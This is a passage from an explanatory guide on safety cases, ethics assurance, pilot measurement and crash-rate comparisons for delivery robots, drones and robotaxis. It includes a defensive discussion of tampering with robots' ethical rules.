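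### Delivery drones

Aviation authorities grant permission for drones, and local councils have much less say. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) standard rules, Part 107, let operators fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds within the pilot's sight. Delivery services usually need to fly further, and companies that do so have generally obtained an air carrier certificate under Part 135, along with exemptions from rules written for aircraft with a pilot on board. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace much of this case-by-case process with standard permits for smaller operations and certificates for larger ones. An applicant should check whether the final rule is in force and whether existing approvals carry over.

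The EU sorts drone flights by risk into open, specific and certified categories. The open category requires no authorisation, but the drone must stay in sight and may not drop anything. Most deliveries therefore belong in the specific category, where the operator submits a risk assessment to the national aviation authority. The usual method, called SORA, scores the danger to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. It separately scores the chance of meeting other aircraft. The two scores determine how much evidence of reliability the operator must provide.

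SORA does not cover noise or privacy, although EU countries can restrict flights over particular areas for either reason. In 2024 the mayor of College Station, Texas, objected to drone noise when Amazon sought to raise its limit there from 200 flights a day to 469. People under a flight path hear the drones even if they ordered nothing. An operator can vary its routes to spread the noise, or send every drone along a main road, where traffic hides some of the noise but the same households are always affected. The same trade-off between equality and total harm arises in the Munich planner, where the harm is injury.

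Drones make privacy harder to protect because they can see over fences. A drone needs a camera to check that a garden is clear before it lowers a parcel, and the camera may also capture the neighbours' gardens. The operator can reduce the intrusion by processing the images on board and deleting them immediately, but this leaves it with less evidence if somebody complains that the drone came down too close to a child.

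An emergency landing raises the most difficult ethical question, because a drone that is losing power can't stop and wait for advice. Suppose it can come down in a nearby car park, with a 2% chance of hitting someone, or try for a school field further away. It has a 20% chance of falling short of the field, into a street where the chance of hitting someone is 5%. If the field is empty, the total risk of trying for it is 1%, half that of the car park. If a class is outside and the chance of hitting a child there is 10%, the total rises to 9%. (All these figures are invented.)

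A population map that gives one figure for the whole day can't distinguish these cases. The operator should choose landing sites before the flights begin, record the hours when each is likely to be empty, and have the drone's camera check for people during the descent. The drone also needs a rule for when every site within reach is occupied. Its enforcement layer has to rank possible landing sites, whereas a delivery robot's can often just stop the robot.

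## Building the safety case

A safety case has to convince someone who did not build the vehicle, such as an approval authority, a city council or the company's own directors. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. The regulator set goals, and the operators, who knew their plants best, had to argue that they had met those goals. The same arrangement suits ethics enforcement because no authority has a standard test for it.

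### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose the delivery company claims that its robots move off a kerb ramp within 10 seconds when a wheelchair user approaches. Its evidence is timings from a closed track. In its argument, the company has to explain why those timings should hold in the town, for example because the robots run the same software there and the ramps have similar slopes. If the track was empty and the high street is crowded, the claim may be false even if the timings are accurate.

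Engineers often draw the case as a tree, using the Goal Structuring Notation that the University of York developed in the 1990s. The main claim goes at the top and the evidence at the bottom, with smaller claims in between. Notes at the side define terms and list assumptions. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, give the usual order of work: state the claim, define its terms, choose a way to argue for it, justify that choice, develop the argument in detail, and attach the evidence. The finished case gives good reasons to believe the main claim, but new facts can overturn it.

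*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023), by the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, requires a defined location because parts of the safety case, such as the route safety review, depend on it. The delivery company could reuse its software tests in a second town, but it would have to survey the pavements again.

### The PRAISE pattern

Safety cases have traditionally dealt with physical harm. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the same method to argue that a system is ethically acceptable. The top claim in their template, PRAISE, is that nobody affected could reasonably object to using the system for its stated purpose in its stated setting. An objection made only to gain an advantage over others would not be reasonable.

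Four principles support this claim. The system should benefit the people it affects (beneficence), cause them no unjustified harm (non-maleficence) and respect their capacity to live by their own reasons (human autonomy). Justice, which has priority, requires that the benefits, remaining risks and constraints on autonomy be distributed fairly. A supporting principle, transparency, requires giving people enough information to check the claims.

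Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary robotaxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area 5 miles wide. The team lists the affected groups and fills in separate tables of benefits, risks and constraints on autonomy. It records the kind and likelihood of each benefit and risk, along with how much each benefit matters to the group and how severe each risk is. The table below combines some of the entries.

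| Group | Benefits | Risks | Concerns about autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, stress, loss of privacy | A woman alone at night may not want the taxi to pick up a drunken party |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, filming, software that detects some groups badly | They need a way to stop or avoid a faulty taxi |
| Human taxi drivers | None listed | Loss of work | None specified |
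| Developer and operator | Profit | Legal, financial and reputational damage | Outside this part of the analysis |

The team then looks for unfair combinations. No group may bear only risk, a group that gains very little must receive compensation, and nobody may suffer an undue constraint on their autonomy. The service is unfair to the taxi drivers unless it offers them something, such as retraining or other work. If the team can't remove an unfair combination, Porter and colleagues assume the service should not go ahead. The team also checks whether the service deepens existing inequalities, for example by forcing poorer residents to go further for an affordable ride.

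Porter and colleagues propose settling the remaining trade-offs through "reflective equilibrium", a procedure associated with Rawls. Specialists and representatives of the affected groups compare their judgements about the service with ethical principles and with practical facts such as cost. They propose changes until everyone can accept the result without an unpalatable compromise. Residents might accept the robotaxis, for instance, if the council publishes air-quality readings and reconsiders the service when the air falls below an agreed standard. An independent person, such as an ethicist, should attend so that the richest participants don't dominate.

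The test for unfair combinations reveals a problem for the delivery company, because a wheelchair user who never orders anything bears the risk of a blocked ramp and gets nothing in return. Rule 1 reduces that risk, but it isn't a benefit to her, because she wouldn't need it without the robots. To offer her a benefit, the company could share its survey of kerb ramps with a navigation app or report broken ramps to the council. It would have to ask wheelchair users whether that is enough.

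Measurement is the main weakness of PRAISE. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that they have no settled way to measure stress, lost privacy or constraints on autonomy. They also leave open how far the list of affected people should extend, for example to workers who mine minerals for the electronics.

### The one real application

The published evaluation of PRAISE concerns a telephone service, not a vehicle. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) applied the template to Dora, an automated voice system that calls NHS patients, for instance after cataract surgery. Over four workshops, they found that existing work on risk had covered clinicians less thoroughly than patients. A clinician might take the blame for a result from Dora even though her employer had decided to use the system without her consent. They proposed remedies that included clearer lines of responsibility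 and letting patients choose a human caller.

If a remote operator has to release a delivery robot based on one poor camera view, the company may blame her for a fault in its own design. PRAISE would prompt the company to list that risk before the trial.

The Dora results are interim, and the participants were the paper's own team. Three of its six authors worked for Ufonia, which makes Dora, and patient representatives and frontline clinicians had yet to join. In August 2026 the University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* page listed no other evaluation, and two searches found no application to a vehicle. PRAISE offers a pilot team useful questions, but there is no evidence yet that it makes a vehicle trial fairer.

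### False and missed interventions

An enforcement layer can cause injuries as well as prevent them, so the safety case has to list the layer's hazards. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander warn that developers of new vehicles are likely to miss some hazards because they have little accident history. The company should therefore record how it compiled the list and who tried to add to it.

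False interventions are most dangerous in traffic. Suppose the layer on the bus company's minibus detects a cyclist who isn't there and brakes from 30 mph at 7 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop. The minibus stops in about 13 metres, so a driver 15 metres behind has 28 metres in which to stop. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react, she covers 20 metres before she brakes and another 13 while braking equally hard, so she hits the minibus.

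If the company caps the ethics layer's braking at 2 metres per second squared, the minibus takes 45 metres to stop, which gives the driver behind enough room. Courtesy to cyclists rarely calls for hard braking, and the collision-avoidance system can still make an emergency stop. The evidence would come from track runs with a second vehicle following, and from a shadow-mode count of false interventions that records the distance to the vehicle behind.

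A more sensitive detector misses fewer people but, as Menon and Alexander point out, may make a vehicle brake for phantom objects. The safety case therefore needs a limit on each kind of error. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite system for spotting wildfires. It must identify 95% of active fires in its images and raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month.

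The company can also reduce the harm from missed interventions by relying less on detection. If its robots never wait on kerb ramps, they can't strand a wheelchair user by blocking the ramp when their cameras miss her. Where a rule depends on detection, people reviewing the video independently should count the misses separately for manual wheelchairs, powered wheelchairs and mobility scooters.

### Conflicts with collision avoidance and failures of the layer

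Rule 1 may require a robot to back off a ramp while a toddler is standing behind the robot. The layer orders the robot to reverse, and collision avoidance stops it. In a first pilot, collision avoidance should always override the layer. The layer must also receive a signal that its order has failed, so that it can use the fallback in Rule 1 and alert the operator. Otherwise, it may keep repeating the order, and the robot may lurch backwards whenever the child moves.

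Menon and Alexander note that engineers have historically considered it infeasible to formally verify a whole vehicle. It is more realistic to verify only the small piece of software that decides which command prevails. A proof that collision avoidance always takes priority would be good evidence, as would simulated runs in which the two systems disagree.

The layer may also crash, freeze or respond too late. A separate timer can detect this and switch the vehicle to a simpler program. Habli and colleagues describe a similar pattern in aviation, where a monitor switches from an AI component to a traditional one when the AI component's performance drops too low.

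If the fallback is simply to stop, the robot may block a ramp or a crossing. A better fallback would be to finish crossing, go to the nearest safe stopping place on its map and wait for the attendant. Engineers can test this by shutting down or delaying the enforcement layer at random moments in hardware-in-the-loop tests and recording where the robot ends up.

### Wrong rules and tampering

A layer can work perfectly and still enforce a bad rule. Menon and Alexander cite a British defence standard that requires developers to preserve the intent of a safety requirement as they break it into more detailed ones. Rule 1 is intended to leave a clear way through, and its detailed version specifies 1 metre of space within 5 seconds. Wheelchair users can best judge whether the detailed version achieves that, so the evidence should include their reports from the track as well as the check for conflicts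 between rules.

Rules and maps also go out of date, for instance when a council moves a ramp or closes a pavement for repairs. The company can give each rule and map entry a review date, and keep robots off a street if nobody has checked its entry by that date. A dated survey and a log of corrections would show that the company keeps to this schedule.

Tampering is harder to prevent. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* reports laboratory experiments in which Vanderelst and Winfield modified a robot that helped a second robot standing in for a human. Very small software changes made the first robot compete with the second or work against it. The first robot used the same ability to predict the second robot's actions whether it was helping, competing or doing harm, so improving that ability also increases the possible harm from misuse.

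Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that robots could authenticate their ethical rules with a secure server, which would disable any robot that failed the check. They consider this feasible but doubt that it would deter a determined designer or hacker. They conclude that engineering alone can't prevent misuse and that governance backed by legislation is necessary.

The company can still make tampering harder and limit the damage. It can require two people to approve every rule change, program the robots to reject files without a valid digital signature, and keep limits on speed and distance in separate software that the rules can't override. A robot that rejects a file should go to a safe stopping place, because disabling it immediately could leave it on a ramp. To gather evidence, the company could audit who can approve changes and hire outside specialists to try to install an altered file.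 Neither check would help if the managers themselves approved a harmful rule.

### What the technical standards require

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and it requires a safety case. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. Higher ratings require more rigorous development. A layer that can brake hard may receive a rating whose requirements research software is unlikely to meet, which is another reason to cap the layer's braking.

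ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera system failing to recognise someone lying under a blanket. Porter and colleagues explain that engineers using such standards tend to start with possible sources of physical harm and the events that could trigger them.

UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, is the closest of the three to a guide for writing the safety case. It sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product must address and calls for independent assessment, but leaves design choices to the company. It does not set a pass mark for safety or criteria for ethical behaviour.

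A company could meet all three standards without having to show that its robots treat people fairly. For example, the robots might give way to wheelchair users but not to parents with pushchairs, exactly as their rules specify, with no malfunction and nobody hurt. The standards are more useful when unfair treatment also creates a physical danger. A careful hazard analysis would include a wheelchair user stuck in the road, because a car could hit her. The two ISO standards are for road vehicles, but the delivery company could apply their methods voluntarily.

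### A fragment for the delivery company

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe from claims that it is safe only under specific constraints. A pilot should state its constraints. The fragment below applies to the stage when an attendant accompanies each robot, and lists the evidence the company would need to collect.

> The **top claim** is that on the mapped routes, by day and with an attendant beside each robot, enforcing Rules 1 and 2 gives wheelchair users a clear way through and gets help for people lying on the ground, without adding an unacceptable risk for anyone. This holds if both rules work in practice and the company has controlled the enforcement layer's own hazards. **Claim 1** is that robots give way to wheelchair users as Rule 1 requires. Independent review of shadow-mode video, with results for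 each type of chair, supports the claim that the robots recognise wheelchair users in time (1.1). Tests of every combination of the rule's conditions, using the software version in the pilot, support the claim that the layer gives the right instruction (1.2). The evidence that the robots carry it out in time (1.3) is times and distances measured on the track, and the evidence that wheelchair users can get past comfortably (1.4) is reports from those who took part in the track tests. **Claim 2**, for Rule 2, is that robots stop for people lying on the ground and get a human response. The evidence that they recognise such people (2.1) comes from track tests with volunteers, who were healthy adults lying in clear view. The company has no evidence that its robots recognise people who have really collapsed, and until it has better evidence, it will rely on the attendants to notice people who need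 help. Track measurements, including tests with a blocked ramp, support the claim that the robots stop at least 2 metres away and stay there until release, except to clear a ramp (2.2). Timings on every route, including places with a weak phone signal, support the claim that alerts reach an operator within 5 seconds (2.3), and unannounced drills at busy times support the claim that operators respond correctly (2.4). **Claim 3** is that the enforcement layer adds no unacceptable risk, and the evidence is the tests and records for each hazard on the company's list.

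Breaking the claims down prevents a good result for one claim from hiding a lack of evidence for another. For example, De Sanctis and colleagues' 750 correct test cases could support claim 1.2. They would not support claim 1.1, because the test program supplied the facts, or claim 1.3, because no real robot had to move out of anyone's way.

Because of this gap, the company can't use this safety case to justify removing the attendants, however well the robots perform under Rule 1. It could narrow the gap by staging more realistic scenes, with people partly hidden or lying in awkward positions. A few weeks on the street may not add much evidence, because the robots may not meet anyone who has collapsed.

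### One case or two

Researchers disagree about how to combine ethics with the safety case. Menon and Alexander, for example, translate ethical principles into safety requirements and argue for them in one assurance case. UK law requires developers to reduce a system's risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but several designs can meet that standard while dividing the risk differently between passengers and pedestrians. A safety case that reports only the total risk would not show which division the developer chose.

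Porter and colleagues argue that safety is itself an ethical concern, so a case for ethical acceptability should include it. Habli and colleagues do this by placing the system safety argument beneath a top-level ethics argument. Porter and colleagues note that other researchers build separate cases for particular ethical properties, such as fairness.

There are practical reasons to keep ethical acceptability separate from safety. A vehicle authority may have no power to judge whether taxi drivers deserve compensation, and PRAISE has no agreed measures for many of its claims. If both subjects share one top claim, a company might also try to excuse a safety problem with the social benefits of its service. But teams writing separate documents can overlook a trade-off. An ethics team may approve Rule 2 because it helps people who have collapsed, while a safety team objects that it leaves robots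 standing in the way of pedestrians.

Two linked cases seem best for a pilot. The safety case should cover every way the enforcement layer could injure someone, including by shifting danger from one group to another. The ethics case should cover who benefits, who consented and whether the remaining burdens are fair. Both should use the same list of hazards, and the company should not be able to use a benefit in the ethics case to excuse breaching a safety limit.

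### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this criticism of safety cases in 2011 and argued that analysts should look for ways the system could be unsafe. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, the official review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades. Habli and colleagues cite the review as a warning that a safety case can become a paper exercise.

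Defenders reply that a written case makes such mistakes easier for others to find. Burr and Leslie explain that internal red teams and external auditors can examine the evidence, the argument and the assumptions. In the delivery company's fragment, an outsider can question claim 2.1 without understanding the software by asking who the volunteers were.

This reply works only if the reviewers get the raw logs and video, including from trials that the company left out, and a contract that pays them the same whatever they conclude. The company could ask one reviewer to write the strongest case against the pilot, with help from disabled pedestrians. It should then answer each objection in the published case or add it to the list of gaps.

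Even so, Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Industries adopt safety cases and independent challenge largely because they seem sensible. The company should therefore judge its reviewers partly by what they change. If they approve the case without adding a hazard, narrowing a claim or asking for another test, the company should find out how closely they examined it.

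## Choosing the measures and the size of the pilot

The delivery company claims in its safety case that its robots give wheelchair users a clear way through. To test this on the street, the company needs a definition of success that two people would apply in the same way, and enough encounters to tell a real effect from chance. It should decide on the definition and the number of encounters before the trial starts.

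### What to count

The basic unit is the qualifying encounter, a real situation in which one of the pilot's rules applies. For Rule 1, an encounter begins when a wheelchair user comes within 10 metres of a robot that has to give way to her. The robots' logs leave out anyone the software missed, so the attendants should press a button whenever a wheelchair user approaches. Reviewers can then watch the full video of a random sample of deliveries to estimate how many encounters the attendants overlooked.

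The company also has to define success by what happens to the wheelchair user. A robot with enforcement switched off isn't set to pull in within 5 seconds, so a comparison based on the wording of Rule 1 would favour enforcement by definition. A fairer test is whether she gets past with at least 1 metre of space, without having to stop, turn back or leave the pavement.

In the table, D is the number of deliveries attempted, E the number of qualifying encounters and C the number handled correctly. N is the number of encounters in which the nominal planner alone would have failed. M and F are the numbers of missed and false interventions, I is the total number of interventions, and H is the number that hurt, endangered or obstructed somebody.

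| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Encounters per 1,000 deliveries | 1,000 × E / D |
| Share handled correctly | C / E |
| Missed interventions | M / N |
| False interventions per 1,000 deliveries | 1,000 × F / D |
| Harmful interventions per 1,000 interventions | 1,000 × H / I |
| Risk to one group of road users | failures with that group / encounters with that group |
| Cost in time | average delivery time with enforcement on − average with it off |
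| Cost in failed deliveries | share that fail with enforcement on − share with it off |
| Encounters avoided per 1,000 deliveries | sum over all streets of r × (u − v) |

In the last row, r is the number of encounters per trip along a street, u is the number of trips along that street per 1,000 deliveries with enforcement off, and v is the same number with enforcement on.

A result can look better or worse depending on the denominator. Suppose the robots handle 513 of 540 encounters correctly (95%) with enforcement on, and 90% correctly with it off. The nominal planner alone would have failed in about 54 of the 540 encounters, so enforcement corrected only half of those failures, assuming it caused no new ones. If 18 of the 27 remaining failures were missed interventions and the other 9 were late ones, enforcement missed a third of the cases in which it was needed. The company should publish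 both the 95% success rate and the one-third miss rate.

The company should define harm in a way that its own procedures can't distort. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined crashes that American operators reported to the federal government and found 791 in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other party was. Automated vehicles are more often the stationary, struck party, so damage alone would not produce this pattern. Jang attributes it to operators towing any vehicle that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Similarly, a count of robots that attendants carried away would partly measure how cautious the attendants were. The company should count injuries, near misses and blocked ramps separately, because in a combined total, a decrease in blocked ramps could hide an injury.

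The measure of avoided encounters is used to check for norm avoidance. Suppose one street has 0.08 encounters per trip and the others average 0.005. With enforcement off, 200 of every 1,000 deliveries use the first street, which gives 16 encounters on that street and 4 elsewhere. If only 100 use it with enforcement on, the robots avoid 7.5 of the 20 encounters without giving way to anyone. On fixed routes, this measure should be close to zero.

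With so many measures, one may improve by chance, so the company should name a main measure in advance. The natural choice is the share of Rule 1 encounters handled correctly.

### Judging encounters without knowing the setting

People who know that enforcement was on may see considerate behaviour because they expect it. The company can reduce this bias by having a panel judge recordings without knowing whether it was on. Three panel members, at least one of them a wheelchair user, watch each clip separately. They answer written questions about how much room the person in the clip had and whether she stopped, turned back or left the pavement, with "can't tell" as an option. Somebody outside the panel removes dates and status displays, shuffles the clips, and includes a few twice to check whether each judge answers consistently.

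The blinding won't be complete, because the panel can infer the setting when a robot backs away from a ramp. The panel should also guess the setting for each clip. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the company should report that and give more weight to measured distances.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, used a similar panel without blinding. Its three authors read reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and decided whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. A verdict of yes, maybe or no stood if two of the three agreed, and they discussed the remaining cases. They counted "maybe" as yes, which could only make the automated vehicles look worse. They also compared their verdicts with mentions of police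 involvement in the reports, which appeared in 16% of the "no" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. The delivery company could check its panel in the same way against the measured gap between robot and wheelchair.

The panel should watch the recordings rather than read the company's descriptions of them. Jang had an AI model extract facts from operators' written accounts of crashes. In 26 of the crashes, the recorded contact areas showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model identified only 7 of these. Jang attributes this to the operators' framing, which influenced the model despite instructions to use only the contact geometry. In 14% of cases in a separate test, changing the operator's name changed the model's answer on whether a crash was reportable.

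The judges will disagree about some clips, and simple percentages make the disagreement look smaller than it is. Suppose two judges watch 100 clips. They both call 5 of them failures and 85 successes, and they disagree about 10. They agree on 90% of the clips, but two people who each called 10% of clips failures at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two judges, corrects for this:

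> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, the judges agreed on 90% of clips and would have agreed on 82% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more judges. Even careful judges can get a low kappa when failures are rare, so the company should also publish the raw counts. Here, the judges agreed on only 5 of the 15 clips that at least one of them called a failure.

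A majority vote can decide each clip for the main result, but it may overrule the judge who knows most about the situation. If wheelchair users call 12% of the clips failures and the other judges call 5% failures, the two groups probably define "a clear way through" differently. The company should then publish both rates and reconsider its definition.

### How many encounters the trial needs

The numbers below are assumptions for the invented trial. Together, the 20 robots make 300 deliveries a day and have one Rule 1 encounter per 50 deliveries, or 6 a day.

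The simplest aim is to show that failures are rare. If the robots complete 300 encounters, which takes 50 days, without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. This follows from the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure. However, even a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 300 encounters without a failure, and a single failure would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

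A clean run also doesn't show that enforcement made the difference, since the nominal planner might have done just as well. For that, the company has to compare encounters with enforcement on and off. The usual formula for the number needed in each arm is:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, at 80%. To detect a fall from 10% to 5%, the company needs about 430 encounters in each arm.

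The formula assumes that encounters are independent. But rain, a street market or roadworks may affect all the encounters on one day, so 6 encounters on the same day give the company less information than 6 on different days. With m encounters a day and a correlation of ρ between them, the company must multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 6 a day and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.25, so each arm needs about 540 encounters, or 90 days, and the whole trial takes about 180 days. The same correction raises the upper limit after 300 clean encounters from 1% to about 1.2%.

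The size of the expected improvement matters far more than the correction:

| Failure rate with enforcement off → on | Encounters per arm, corrected | Days for both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 2% | 170 | 56 |
| 10% → 5% | 540 | 180 |
| 10% → 8% | 4,000 | 1,340 |

A pilot of this size would need nearly four years, rather than 180 days, to detect a fall from 10% to 8%. If the company would consider such a small improvement worthwhile, it needs more robots or a different design. If not, it should say before the trial that an inconclusive result after 180 days will count against paying for the enforcement layer.

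Repeated meetings with the same people are harder to allow for. A small town may have only a few dozen wheelchair users who regularly travel the robots' routes, so 540 encounters might involve only 30 people. Some will learn how to get past a robot whatever it does. With consent, the panel's assistants can record which encounters involve the same person so that the analysis can allow for the repetition, but the result will still depend heavily on how those 30 people move.

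### Shadow mode and random days

Shadow mode is the cheapest way to get the numbers the calculation needs. Over 50 days with the robots following the nominal planner, the company would learn the encounter rate, the failure rate without enforcement and how much results vary from day to day. If 30 of the first 300 encounters were failures, the true rate would probably lie between 7% and 14%. The company would also learn how often the layer would have intervened wrongly, but nothing about the harm or delay that interventions cause.

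The company can compare results by switching enforcement on for some days and off for others. It should choose the days at random in pairs, for instance by tossing a coin to decide which of two consecutive Tuesdays is "on", so that both arms include equal numbers of market days and quiet Sundays. All the robots should have the same setting on a given day. If only half of them gave way, people on the pavement would have to guess which kind was approaching, and their hesitation would affect both sets of results.

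This design gives the best evidence that enforcement caused an improvement, but people's habits can carry over from one day to the next. A wheelchair user who found a robot in her way on Monday may cross the road when she sees one on Tuesday, whichever setting it has. That would reduce the number of encounters in both arms and make the two settings look more alike. The pilot could instead switch settings weekly and discard data from the first day or two after each change, but it would need to run longer.

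The off days also need an ethical justification. The company would be running robots without a protection it hopes will work, among people who haven't agreed to take part. It can defend this if it doesn't yet know whether enforcement helps and if attendants move any robot that gets in someone's way. An encounter in which an attendant steps in still counts as a failure. The company should agree in advance with an outside reviewer on how bad the results in either arm can get before the comparison must stop.

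### Why Rule 2 needs staged encounters

Suppose a robot comes across someone lying on the ground once per 100,000 deliveries. At 300 deliveries a day, the fleet will average one such encounter about every 333 days, and it has a 58% chance of having none during the 180-day trial.

To be 95% confident that robots miss fewer than 5% of people on the ground, the company needs 59 encounters without a miss. These would take about 54 years on the street, too long for any realistic extension of the trial, but volunteers could provide them in a week or two.

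The 59 encounters have to differ from one another. If one volunteer lies on the same mat 59 times, the company has tested only one situation. It should vary the person, clothing, posture, light, surface and street, and randomize the order. Staging the encounters also lets the company repeat a scene with enforcement on and off, or add a wheelchair user who needs the ramp where the robot has stopped. For scenes on the street, the company has to warn the ambulance service and have someone there to reassure passers-by.

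Staged tests show how robots respond to situations the company thought of, but not how often those situations occur. Tests with healthy volunteers also don't close the safety case's gap about people who have really collapsed. Any published claim about Rule 2 should describe the scenes and make clear that they were staged.

### Watching the street in Stockholm

All these designs count things defined in advance. *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* (Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that starts instead from what happens on the street. It follows Sweden's first fleet of unaccompanied delivery robots, which Starship Technologies runs in Södermalm, a dense part of Stockholm with narrow pavements, snow and dark winters. The white paper presents the study's design and lessons from the project's first three months.

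For two years, researchers will walk behind robots and record what happens with video, photographs and field notes. They adapt methods from William H. Whyte, an American sociologist who systematically observed how people used public spaces. They are interested in everyone on the street, including cyclists, restaurant staff and children, most of whom never order anything. In online meetings and full-day workshops, they then show collections of clips to Starship, the City of Stockholm, the Swedish Transport Agency and a group that helps develop the ISO 4448 standard. The partners have also followed a delivery through the city together.

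This method can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. For example, the team saw that stalls selling Christmas trees affected the robots' routes. In discussions, the partners also found a legal problem. Sweden classes the robots as motorised equipment, so if the city used that classification to ban them from very narrow streets, it would ban motorbikes there too.

Pelikan and colleagues report no encounter counts or outcome figures and do not experiment with the robots' behaviour, so their design can't show whether an ethical rule works. They acknowledge that the partners differ in power, since Starship depends on a permit from an authority that attends the same meetings. An operator in that position may be reluctant to point out its robots' failures. The listed partners include no organisations of disabled people, although these could notice things in the clips that the others would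 miss.

The delivery company could use this kind of observation before it decides on its measures, and again during the trial. Researchers who follow a robot see only the people near it, so others should stay at a kerb ramp for whole days and watch everybody who uses it. They may notice a wheelchair user who sees a robot at the far end of the street and turns round. This is not a qualifying encounter, because she is outside the 10-metre limit, but the robot has still affected her journey.

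### Why crash counts need so many miles

Regulators and the public usually judge automated vehicles by their crashes, but a small pilot can't produce that evidence. If each of the company's deliveries covers 2 miles, its robots will travel only 108,000 miles in 180 days.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet of automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it did no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Demonstrating a modest improvement over human drivers would take billions of miles.

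The calculation was a strong argument against relying on test driving alone when fleets were small. The American robotaxi company Waymo has since nearly reached the distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. This allows comparisons for more common kinds of crash, but it doesn't complete the demonstration that Kalra and Paddock described, which concerned deaths alone, because Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries.

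### What the robotaxi comparisons found

The latest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), by Waymo's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo applies the same method to newer mileage on its website, but those totals have not been peer reviewed.

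Teoh and colleagues provide an independent check in a preprint submitted to a journal. They used Waymo's mileage because no other company publishes enough mileage data. They counted 64 crashes serious enough to report in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The table compares their results with Waymo's, but for pedestrians and cyclists it covers all reportable crashes from their study and only injury crashes from Waymo's.

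| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | about 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Injury crashes compared with human drivers | 81% lower | 82% lower |
| Crashes with pedestrians | 76% lower (1 crash) | 93% lower (7 crashes) |
| Crashes with cyclists | 19% higher (3 crashes) | 86% lower (9 crashes) |
| Human injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 |

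The two sources agree closely about injuries overall but disagree about cyclists. Teoh and colleagues' figure for cyclists rests on only three crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to 269% higher than for human drivers. Waymo's 86% reduction falls outside that range, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The two studies also cover different periods and count different crashes. Operators must report even trivial contact with a cyclist, while human drivers often don't report it, and this would make Waymo look worse in Teoh and colleagues' figures.

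The last row shows how much depends on the human baseline. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so it raises the human rate to compensate. It also gives more weight to the busier parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes across the whole urban area without either adjustment. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting baselines differ by a factor of five.

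Empty cars also complicate the injury figures. Nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. That is a real benefit, but it is not evidence of better driving. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes above a severity threshold, drawn from several operators, involved an injury, against 66% for human drivers. Among the automated vehicles with passengers, the share was 44%. On these figures, empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven crashes.

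These comparisons also use average human driving as the baseline, which is a lower standard than the competent and careful driver in the approval rules. Teoh and colleagues say that a crash rate below their benchmark does not make a vehicle "safe". Waymo says its comparison isn't meant to determine what is safe enough, and leaves that judgement to its safety case.

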